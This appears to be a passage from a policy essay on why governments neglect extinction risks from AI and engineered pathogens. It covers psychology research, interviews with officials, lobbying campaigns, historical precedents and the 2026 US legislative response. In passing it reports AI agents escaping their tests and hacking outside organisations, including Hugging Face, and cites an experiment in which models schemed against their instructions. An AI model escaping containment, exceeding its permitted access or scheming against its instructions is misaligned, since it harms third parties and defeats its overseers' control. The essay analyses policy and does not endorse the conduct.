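Another experiment taught people to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences, using examples such as a volcano that might kill thousands. The training took 10 to 15 minutes, and most participants passed the practice questions. The training had no effect on their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%.

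Coleman and colleagues think that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 for the everyday issue to +3 for extinction, the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the training experiment two months later. Both groups were online samples of Americans, but the order of the questions differed. The gap between the two averages is much larger than the effect of either lesson, so people's priorities may depend heavily on what they have just been reading.

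People who give extinction risk a low priority are not necessarily wrong. They may think relieving suffering now matters more than protecting the future, or they may think prevention is possible but doubt that governments know how to achieve it. That doubt is reasonable for AI, because even specialists disagree about which policies would help. The most recent of these surveys dates from March 2024, before AI became a major election issue, and none asked people to rank the risk from AI separately.

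### From individuals to governments

Governments do not necessarily repeat the errors that individuals make in laboratory studies, because officials have analysts who can calculate the size of harms too large to grasp intuitively. When a US agency multiplies the lives a rule would save by a fixed value per life, 200,000 lives count for 100 times as much as 2,000. Specialist knowledge can also correct the habit of judging how risky something is by how much one likes it. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, financial analysts expected unfamiliar shares they liked to be both safer and more profitable, but with familiar shares they correctly expected higher returns from riskier ones.

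Analysts make their own mistakes, however. Researchers once asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. Warnings about bias do not always help. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, 24% of people told only what a city knew before a flood thought it should have taken precautions. Among people also told that the flood had happened, 57% thought so. The figure was 56% in another group told about the flood but asked to ignore it.

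A cost-benefit analysis of extinction risk helps only if someone asks for it. The White House office that reviews federal rules does not examine which problems agencies leave alone, so a mistaken intuition could keep extinction risk from ever reaching an analyst. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes adding instructions on catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4, the government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and issuing an order that would require agencies to report on such risks. Nathan and Hyams describe another remedy, commissioners for future generations, who press legislators to consider the long-term effects of new laws.

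Even a sound estimate may not lead to action. Woocher (2008), reviewing psychological research for people who give early warning of conflicts, expected analysts to overestimate risks and expected resistance to prevention from policymakers, who would rather risk a greater loss later than accept a certain one now. These predictions come largely from studies of individuals, but New Orleans is an example of policymakers resisting prevention. The government had published odds for the flood and still underprepared.

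Groups can also fail in ways that individuals do not. In a 1960s experiment, smoke entered a room where participants were sitting. When participants were alone, 75% reported it, but in groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure was 10%. People look to others to decide whether something is an emergency, while those others do the same and try to appear calm. Yudkowsky suggests this is one reason so few people act on existential risks. The same thing might happen in a legislature where many members are privately worried and each takes the others' silence as reassurance, although nobody has tested this on legislators.

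Some behaviour that looks like bias may be self-interest. Lipsitch (2016) argues that companies, individuals and governments can have rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as less likely than they are. A company that owns $1 billion cannot pay for a disaster that costs $100 billion, so it has little reason to care whether the damage might be ten times larger. Wiener uses the term "underdeterrence" for similar cases, in which the threat of being punished or having to pay compensation is too weak to restrain those who create the danger. Compulsory insurance might change such a company's behaviour, but better information about probabilities would not.

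Governments have also acted on dangers that no living person has experienced. The United States has searched for large asteroids, and Congress ordered an assessment of risks that could end humanity. Those decisions show that officials can overcome any difficulty they have imagining extinction, at least when the cost is low.

Yudkowsky cautions that, with his own method, almost any opponent's view will seem to match some known bias, so a critic should first show that the opponent is wrong about the facts. An official who gives little attention to extinction may be suffering from scope insensitivity, or may have concluded that the superforecasters are right and that no available policy would help.

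## How expert warnings lose force on the way to policymakers

Even officials who judge risks well need warnings to reach them in a form they can use. Nathan and Hyams looked most closely at what happens to warnings along the way, in interviews about what stops governments from dealing with global catastrophic risks.

### Sixteen people in policy

The 16 interviewees worked for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, or for companies and non-profits working on the same subjects. Nathan and Hyams interviewed each of them for 30 to 80 minutes about the dangers of new technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what stood in the way. They then grouped the ideas that recurred in the transcripts into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

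The scepticism was about existing policy, not about the danger. Several interviewees expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before COVID-19 arrived, a senior adviser recalled that the United States had rethought homeland security only after the attacks of September 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. People whose jobs involved solving specific problems tended to move quickly from distant threats to achievable improvements. Early in the pandemic, one British research official was asked about future technology and was soon discussing lessons from COVID-19 about red tape.

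Realism meant being aware of power and scarce resources. Interviewees described governments that put their own citizens first and international civil servants who act on member states' instructions. Interviewees also mentioned short electoral horizons, but a former government researcher thought lack of time might matter as much, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

The interviewees were more hopeful about influencing policy. Many thought that one well-placed person could change it by choosing the right words early enough. One had persuaded an aide to a member of Congress to make a small change to the wording of a directive, which sent significant funding to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

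Several interviewees placed their greatest hopes outside government, in scientists' codes of conduct, research funders, investors and insurers. One suggested rewarding scientists who work with policymakers on safety, since profit and academic promotion give them little reason to do so. The director of a non-profit warned that businesses may escape local rules by moving to places without them.

Nathan and Hyams concluded that the obstacles include economic and military competition and short-term incentives. They also found that policymakers lack a shared language for small risks of very bad outcomes, and that the subject tends to be overlooked almost by accident. The interviewees named no new psychological obstacles. This counts somewhat against the view that errors of judgement are the main problem, though people are not good at noticing their own biases.

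Nathan and Hyams's sample had only 16 people and grew through personal contacts, so it can show that an obstacle exists in some offices but not how common it is. It probably also includes more people who take catastrophe seriously than a random group of officials would. Nathan and Hyams accept that their results do not generalise to all policymaking.

### Four places where a warning fails

A warning about extinction from AI can lose force before any official considers its merits, because other experts reject it in public. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning in May 2023. That October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation (Bordelon, 2023), quoted specialists who thought the focus on extinction was a mistake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an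 AI Bill of Rights, called it "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared it would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

A legislator with no technical training can't easily tell which experts to believe, and waiting feels like the neutral choice. But legislators sometimes take a warning seriously even when experts disagree. After hearing Jeff Alstott of RAND and other witnesses that autumn, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following year, he and three other senators published a framework for extreme AI risks.

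The scenario also sounds like a film plot, and Venkatasubramanian mocked it by mentioning *Terminator*. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and would strike officials as "too far out". This person preferred "tail end risk mitigation", a duller phrase that is closer to what officials already work on. Another hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". That label can harm a civil servant's career whether or not the evidence for the risk is good.

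Everyday experience of AI can make the danger seem even less real. Leticia García Martínez briefs British politicians for the campaign group ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that a parliamentary aide once told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian accepted that a company might build a dangerous system but assumed that its board would stop it.

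A warning that gets past this may still have no obvious recipient. An expert on health security gave Nathan and Hyams the example of a health ministry that understands the danger but has to ask the treasury for money for "preparedness". The treasury asks what the word means and what return it will get, and budget officials have no standard definition to work with.

Even more offices share responsibility for AI. In the United States, the departments of defence, homeland security and state all had AI policy staff in 2023, as did the science committee in the House and the commerce committee in the Senate. Each could reasonably assume another was handling the worst case. This problem has shrunk since the interviews. Britain now has an institute that tests advanced AI, and US law has made the homeland security department responsible for assessing existential risks. The more common problem now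 is that no office is responsible for acting on the assessments.

Finally, many experts warn policymakers without requesting a specific action. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts that a parliamentarian interrupted halfway through one briefing to ask, "what can I do about it?" The politician could go home very aware of the danger and still not know what to do next. A complaint about a bus route is much easier to handle, because an MP knows whom to write to. García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

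By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had agreed to support her group's campaign statement. She treats this as better evidence than compliments, since politicians are polite to almost everyone who visits them. But signing a statement is a small favour, and it is weak evidence of how someone would vote on a costly law.

Lack of time makes all four problems worse. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. Without staff to check the arguments, parliamentarians have to judge a warning by how respectable it and its messengers seem.

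### Whether the stigma is fading

The MPs and aides who first saw ControlAI's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it, according to García Martínez. The first ten were the hardest to persuade. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and the campaign spread with less effort.

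One would expect this pattern if fear of looking foolish had been holding people back, because supporting a cause carries less reputational risk as others join. In the smoke-filled room experiment, people similarly judged the emergency by how calm everyone else seemed.

There are reasons to discount the figure. It comes from a campaign group describing its own success, and 100 is only about 6% of the roughly 1,700 members of the Commons, the Lords and the three devolved legislatures. The wording also attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, so a politician can sign without personally claiming that AI might kill everyone.

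Proposed laws are stronger evidence. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties backed a Commons amendment that would create legal powers for a catastrophic AI emergency, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. At least two of the MPs had signed ControlAI's statement. The Canadian Parliament has held hearings on superintelligence, and Andrea partly credits ControlAI for them in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. Several witnesses came from organisations that campaign on the issue, so the hearings are better evidence of the committee's willingness to listen than of its members' beliefs.

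IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban developing superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican with very different politics, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and wrote of "AI models going rogue". Neither seems to have worried about sounding alarmist. But both acted after the attack, so their language may reflect alarm at one event more than a gradual change in what politicians can respectably say.

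The stigma around AI has probably weakened since 2020, although nobody has repeated the interviews to check. None of this evidence shows that politicians have become more willing to talk about engineered pathogens.

### Why biosecurity specialists may keep quiet

Some of the silence about pathogens is deliberate, because spreading true information can itself create a risk, known as an information hazard. These hazards are a particular concern in biology. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the main security worry is shifting from biological materials to biological knowledge, which existing safeguards handle poorly. Knowledge is harder to contain than a dangerous sample because a published method cannot be taken back.

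They advise researchers to think about the hazards before an experiment begins and to ask how much the results would help defenders and attackers. Researchers should then share what they learn in the way that most favours the defenders, which often means telling only a few people who can fix a problem.

Computer security researchers tend to do the opposite and publish the flaws they find, and *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* explains why the two fields differ. When somebody publishes a flaw in a program, its maker can repair it, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users can protect themselves fairly easily. Publicity also puts pressure on slow companies. Human biology has no manufacturer to issue a repair. A specific remedy such as a vaccine can take years, and a general one may not exist, so publicity could help an attacker long before it helped anyone else.

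Suppose a biosecurity adviser asks a finance ministry to pay for protection against an engineered pandemic. The ministry will want to know what kind of attack the adviser fears, why it is plausible and how the money would help. A full answer might give an attacker ideas, so the adviser stays vague and the ministry has to take the danger on trust. A journalist faces the same difficulty and may choose an easier story.

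Secrecy also distorts debate about the size of the risk. A sceptic can explain in public why building a deadly virus is hard, as Eric Xing did with his comparison to Lego. A specialist who knows of a flaw in that reasoning may think that pointing it out is unsafe. The public then hears the reassuring side in more detail. But secrecy can also protect a bad argument from criticism, and outsiders cannot tell an exaggerated warning from a sound one.

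AI campaigners can show politicians evidence of the risk more easily than biosecurity campaigners, who could not safely demonstrate how someone might make a pathogen more dangerous. García Martínez refers politicians to a published experiment in which AI models schemed against their instructions, and to a video that explains it in under two minutes.

Some specialists think caution about discussing threats can go too far. *Anonymous answers*, a collection of expert views from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes one who believes people underestimate bad actors and says, "We have to talk about these threats." The same expert would still withhold recipes, step-by-step descriptions and very specific ideas.

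A politician can safely say that someone might engineer a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 and that companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA. Beckstead and Ord covered engineered pathogens in an official British publication. Information hazards are therefore a better explanation for the lack of detail in public discussion than for a whole legislature never mentioning the subject.

Some experts also stay silent for less principled reasons. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees recalled the dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities so that scientists can study them. Some of the scientists involved were surprised that their work concerned the public at all, and the interviewee thought that many "don't want to be bothered".

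### Who is giving the warning

Officials who cannot check a warning will look at who is giving it. Few people study existential risk, and some of the sharpest criticism of them has come from within the field. Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working at two of the field's best-known centres, in Oxford and Cambridge. The paper lists the wealthy donors who had funded much of the field. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked.

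The largest donor on their list was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation founded by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By December 2021 it had given more than $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to projects on risks from AI, though not all of the AI money went to work on existential risk.

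Cremer and Kemp also argue, in a later version published as a book chapter (*Democratising Risk*, 2024), that the field's founding texts contain an unusual view of what the future is for. Under Bostrom's definition, failing to reach a very advanced stage of technology is an existential catastrophe. A peaceful society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would count as one, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

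Values influence policy advice because they affect which risks seem worth taking. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next century, yet Cremer and Kemp point out that he recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. A think tank then repeated that recommendation in a report for British policymakers. Someone who did not regard advanced technology as essential to a good future might have preferred a moratorium.

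They also fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, as the United States used the threat of nuclear war to justify extreme secrecy. They propose studying extinction separately from the question of what future would be best, bringing in a wider range of researchers, and letting citizens deliberate on which risks to accept.

The criticism applies more strongly to some uses of "existential risk" than to concern about extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people could agree that extinction is worth avoiding, and Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention doesn't depend on a particular view of the distant future. Many researchers outside this small field also answered the AI Impacts surveys. The complaint that moratoriums are neglected is less accurate now that ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

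An official with no time to examine the evidence may doubt a claim because it comes from a narrow group, even though the claim could still be true. Opponents can also present the group's advice as the private enthusiasm of a few rich people.

### The dispute over advisers in Washington

In October 2023, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

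Critics thought the fellows would push Congress to focus on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms. They also said the donors might profit. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Some people in the network wanted the government to license advanced AI, which Raji thought would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

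Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy denied that money was the motive. He said the 2017 grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that strict rules would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also received large grants, said donors did not control their conclusions.

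The denials about screening are not fully convincing. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 inviting candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed "ideological diversity". He shows who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that a fellow changed a bill to benefit a donor. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked on biosecurity and, according to the senator's spokesperson, had little to do with AI policy.

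Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, compared the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies spent on lobbying the federal government in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside only about $3 million for the first group of fellows, but its grants to think tanks were much larger. The Georgetown centre alone had received $97 million in two grants since 2019.

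The programme also met a real need. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes policymakers struggling to keep up with technology and presents one- or two-year fellows with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology as a way to help them. Zwetsloot said he would prefer governments to employ enough experts of their own. Until they do, outside funders will pay for much of the expertise, and critics can question their motives. The argument continued after Donald Trump returned to office, when Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* again examined Horizon's links to its first donor.

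### Influence without public debate

A field can therefore influence officials considerably while voters hear little about it. The aide who changed a directive needed to persuade almost nobody. In April 2023 Alstott wrote a proposal for AI licensing and, by his own account, shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. The plan was circulating in Congress before the public could read it. According to Bordelon, Alstott asked other recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND's spokesperson said this was because the document was not yet final.

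Advocates have practical reasons to work this way. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees said that individuals can rarely make a difference after politicians have taken fixed positions, which is a reason to settle the details before a subject becomes well known. Officials also respond better to familiar terms. An adviser who replaces "extinction" with "tail end risk mitigation" may win a budget line that a count of public mentions of extinction would miss.

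Nathan and Hyams think quiet influence can fix problems caused by oversights or poor wording, but not those caused by rivalry between states or pressure from elections. Those need support from politicians and voters, and blunt language about global catastrophe may win it more effectively than technical phrases. Quiet influence is also easily lost when a sympathetic aide leaves, and it looks bad when a reporter finds out about it.

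ControlAI seeks public commitments first, on the theory that politicians will not act on a danger until they know their colleagues and constituents recognise it too. García Martínez says the campaign spread partly because more constituents wrote to their MPs and partly because politicians could already see harms from AI, such as sexualised deepfakes.

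## How events and nearer harms decide what reaches the agenda

A well-presented warning still has to compete with everything else officials could be working on. Scholars have studied that competition since the 1970s, mostly through problems that had already hurt people, such as pollution and oil spills. Three of their models lead to different expectations about how warnings of a disaster that has never happened will fare.

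### Three models of attention

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s about how issues in health and transport came up for decision. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that flow more or less separately: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop policies that may go unused for years, and elections and public mood change what politicians want. Governments act when somebody brings the three together during a "policy window", which usually closes quickly.

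Kingdon's model allows for action before a disaster, because a report or a worrying trend can also make people see a problem. But a warning achieves little if no workable policy is ready or if the people in power don't want one.

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In a 1972 essay on environmental concern, he described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it, until an alarming event makes people eager to solve it. People then learn what a solution would cost and lose interest. Downs expected this cycle when few people suffer from a problem, when its causes benefit many others, and when it stops supplying exciting news. Extinction risk from AI fits all three conditions, since nobody has yet suffered from it, the products are useful, and a disaster that has not happened makes dull news. Downs added that the agencies and laws created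 while interest is high tend to survive after it fades.

Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and reaches the public and policymakers at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that an event mattered more when organised groups were ready to use it. For instance, Congress had argued over an oil pollution law for more than a decade, but passed it little more than a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989.

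Human extinction can't be a focusing event, because nobody would be left to respond. A smaller accident could be, since Birkland counts events that reveal a greater danger as focusing events. But lawmakers would then probably write rules for that accident rather than for the risk of extinction.

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb that the United States was testing in the Pacific exploded with more than twice the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and all 23 crew members fell ill. One died that September. In the following years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such tests, in milk and in children's teeth.

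The law took nine years. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the US Senate approved it the next month by 80 votes to 19. This fits Kingdon's streams well. Parents could easily picture the problem of fallout in their children's milk, diplomats had been working on a ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to want an agreement.

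Public attention to nuclear war then fell sharply. The historian Paul Boyer reported that 64% of Americans named it as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The treaty had ended most of the fallout, but testing continued underground and the US stockpile kept growing until the late 1960s, when it passed 30,000 warheads. The treaty was not the only reason people stopped worrying, as relations with Moscow had improved and Vietnam soon took over the news. Still, once governments had dealt with fallout, which people could measure in their children, interest in the much larger danger of nuclear war fell even though that danger remained.

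The best-known political use of nuclear fear came during this decline. On 7 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's campaign aired the "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small girl counts petals until a man's voice begins a countdown and a nuclear bomb explodes. The campaign paid for only one showing, but news programmes repeated it. The advertisement didn't name Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the test ban and spoken casually about using nuclear weapons. Another advertisement that month showed a girl eating ice cream while a woman explained strontium-90 and criticised Goldwater's vote.

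Johnson was already far ahead, so the "Daisy" ad probably didn't decide the election. It shows that a candidate can campaign on a danger to everybody when the danger is easy to blame on the other side, but the ad came with no new arms control policy.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement grew without a disaster. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A new arms race alarmed people, as did officials in Ronald Reagan's administration who talked about surviving a nuclear war. As many as a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That year voters approved a freeze in most of the states that held referendums, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

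The resolution had no legal force, and the Senate rejected a freeze later that year. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, and the movement shrank. Three years later Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their medium-range ground-launched missiles. Historians still disagree about how much credit the movement deserves.

The freeze counts against the idea that only an event can put an extreme danger on the agenda, but its supporters had something close to an event in living memory. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on winning public support for AI regulation, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. They think it worked because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and millions of viewers remembered the bombing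 of the Second World War. People warning about AI have no comparable public memory to draw on.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg dropped the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of work until they understood the risks.

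In February 1975, before anyone had been hurt by recombinant DNA research, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. They proposed sealed laboratories for the riskiest experiments and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, issued official guidelines based on these proposals in June 1976.

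Attention then followed something like Downs's cycle. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings and passed its own rules, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, none of which became law. As experiments went ahead without accidents, scientists lobbied more, the public lost interest, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines.

Asilomar is the clearest of these cases of action before harm, but the conditions were unusually good. Only a few hundred specialists could do the experiments, most of them depended on the same funders, and no company yet had a product to protect. Containment was already familiar from work on infectious diseases. The organisers also kept the subject narrow and deliberately left out biological weapons. The guidelines covered research accidents, but the agenda did not include the deliberate creation of a dangerous pathogen,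 which is the possibility that worries people most today.

### After Covid-19

Covid-19 met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, directly or through its effects on health care. Governments responded mostly with relief spending, as Healy and Malhotra's work on disaster spending would predict. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion, and the $88.2 billion President Biden requested for biological preparedness was less than 2% of that.

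Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. The Trump administration left it with almost no staff in 2025. That August, the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although the technology can produce a trial vaccine against a new virus within weeks. Downs expected boredom to end a period of reform, but new agencies to survive. After Covid-19, many voters were angry about lockdowns and vaccine rules rather than bored, and preparedness became associated with both.

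The international response lasted longer. Countries began negotiating a pandemic treaty in late 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States had left the talks. The agreement could not open for signature until countries agreed on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. After that, 60 countries have to ratify it before it takes effect.

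Covid-19 was one of the worst pandemics in a century, but more than three years of negotiations produced an agreement that was not yet binding. Its main provisions cover monitoring outbreaks, keeping supplies ready and sharing vaccines. These measures would also help against an engineered pathogen, but Covid-19 gave negotiators little reason to plan for one that could kill most of humanity.

### AI from Bletchley to Paris

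AI first came onto the agenda through warnings rather than an accident. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The single-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the leading laboratories did not pause. They were competing for customers and had no common funder that could require them to stop.

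Governments still reacted quickly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests, began work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and told agencies to deal with discrimination by AI systems. A few days later Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments announced public institutes to test advanced AI.

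Nearer harms had already begun to compete with extinction for attention. In a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, used the word "existential" to cover present harms too. She described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

Voters had little part in this. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 letters and after Bletchley. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Downs's cycle starts with an alarmed public, but in 2023 the alarm was mostly among experts, officials and journalists, so a new government could easily drop the issue.

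Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month France hosted a summit, renamed the AI Action Summit, that put much more emphasis on investment, jobs and access to the technology. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

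This resembles the stage Downs describes in which people discover the cost of a solution. Leaders had begun to think that caution would mean losing business to other countries. But the British institute survived and kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

### The incidents of 2026

Events put AI safety back on the agenda in Washington. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their tests and hacked other organisations. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 Democrats in the House, wrote to the Speaker on 10 August to ask for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They warned that hospitals and banks could be next and that Congress had to act before "a much larger catastrophe". They then turned to job losses and did not mention extinction.

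Senator Bernie Sanders did treat the incidents as a sign of something worse. On 3 September, citing the attack on Hugging Face, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. He also wanted the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

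Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic five days later. He warned of extinction itself, and colleagues still at the company supported his warning. One of them, Samuel Marks, said that developers keep going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected angry reactions to Congress's inaction. Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, a policy group, wrote that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

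Coxon's warning had some effect on senators, but it seems more likely to have added urgency to a bipartisan safety bill than to have prompted it. IAPP describes the bill as largely motivated by his resignation, but Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that it was already in progress two days after he announced he was resigning. The senators involved were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Gold's sources thought theirs was the only bill with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week.

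OpenAI also wanted a law. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now", using Kingdon's term.

The senators' aims were narrower than Coxon's fears. Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". This was one of the few times engineered pathogens came up in the federal debate of 2026, and they did so because of AI. The draft would have given AI developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering whether the commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps. The bill would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws on AI, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe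 models* (2026).

The negotiators soon disagreed over how far the bill should go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

On the same day, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord. Because it was voluntary, it was quicker to agree than a law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold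 & Porter, notes that the order places no obligations on private companies and has no enforcement provision.

### Where the federal response stood in December

On 3 December, the administration met the companies that signed the accord and they agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and a board committee should meet to check whether it has complied.

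One purpose of the controls is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as happened in the summer. This kind of response fits Birkland's model, and the controls may well help with larger dangers too. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord includes no penalty for ignoring it.

The Senate bill had not become law. Cruz said in November that he hoped Republicans and Democrats would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" to stop a system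 that has gone wrong. Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether to override state laws.

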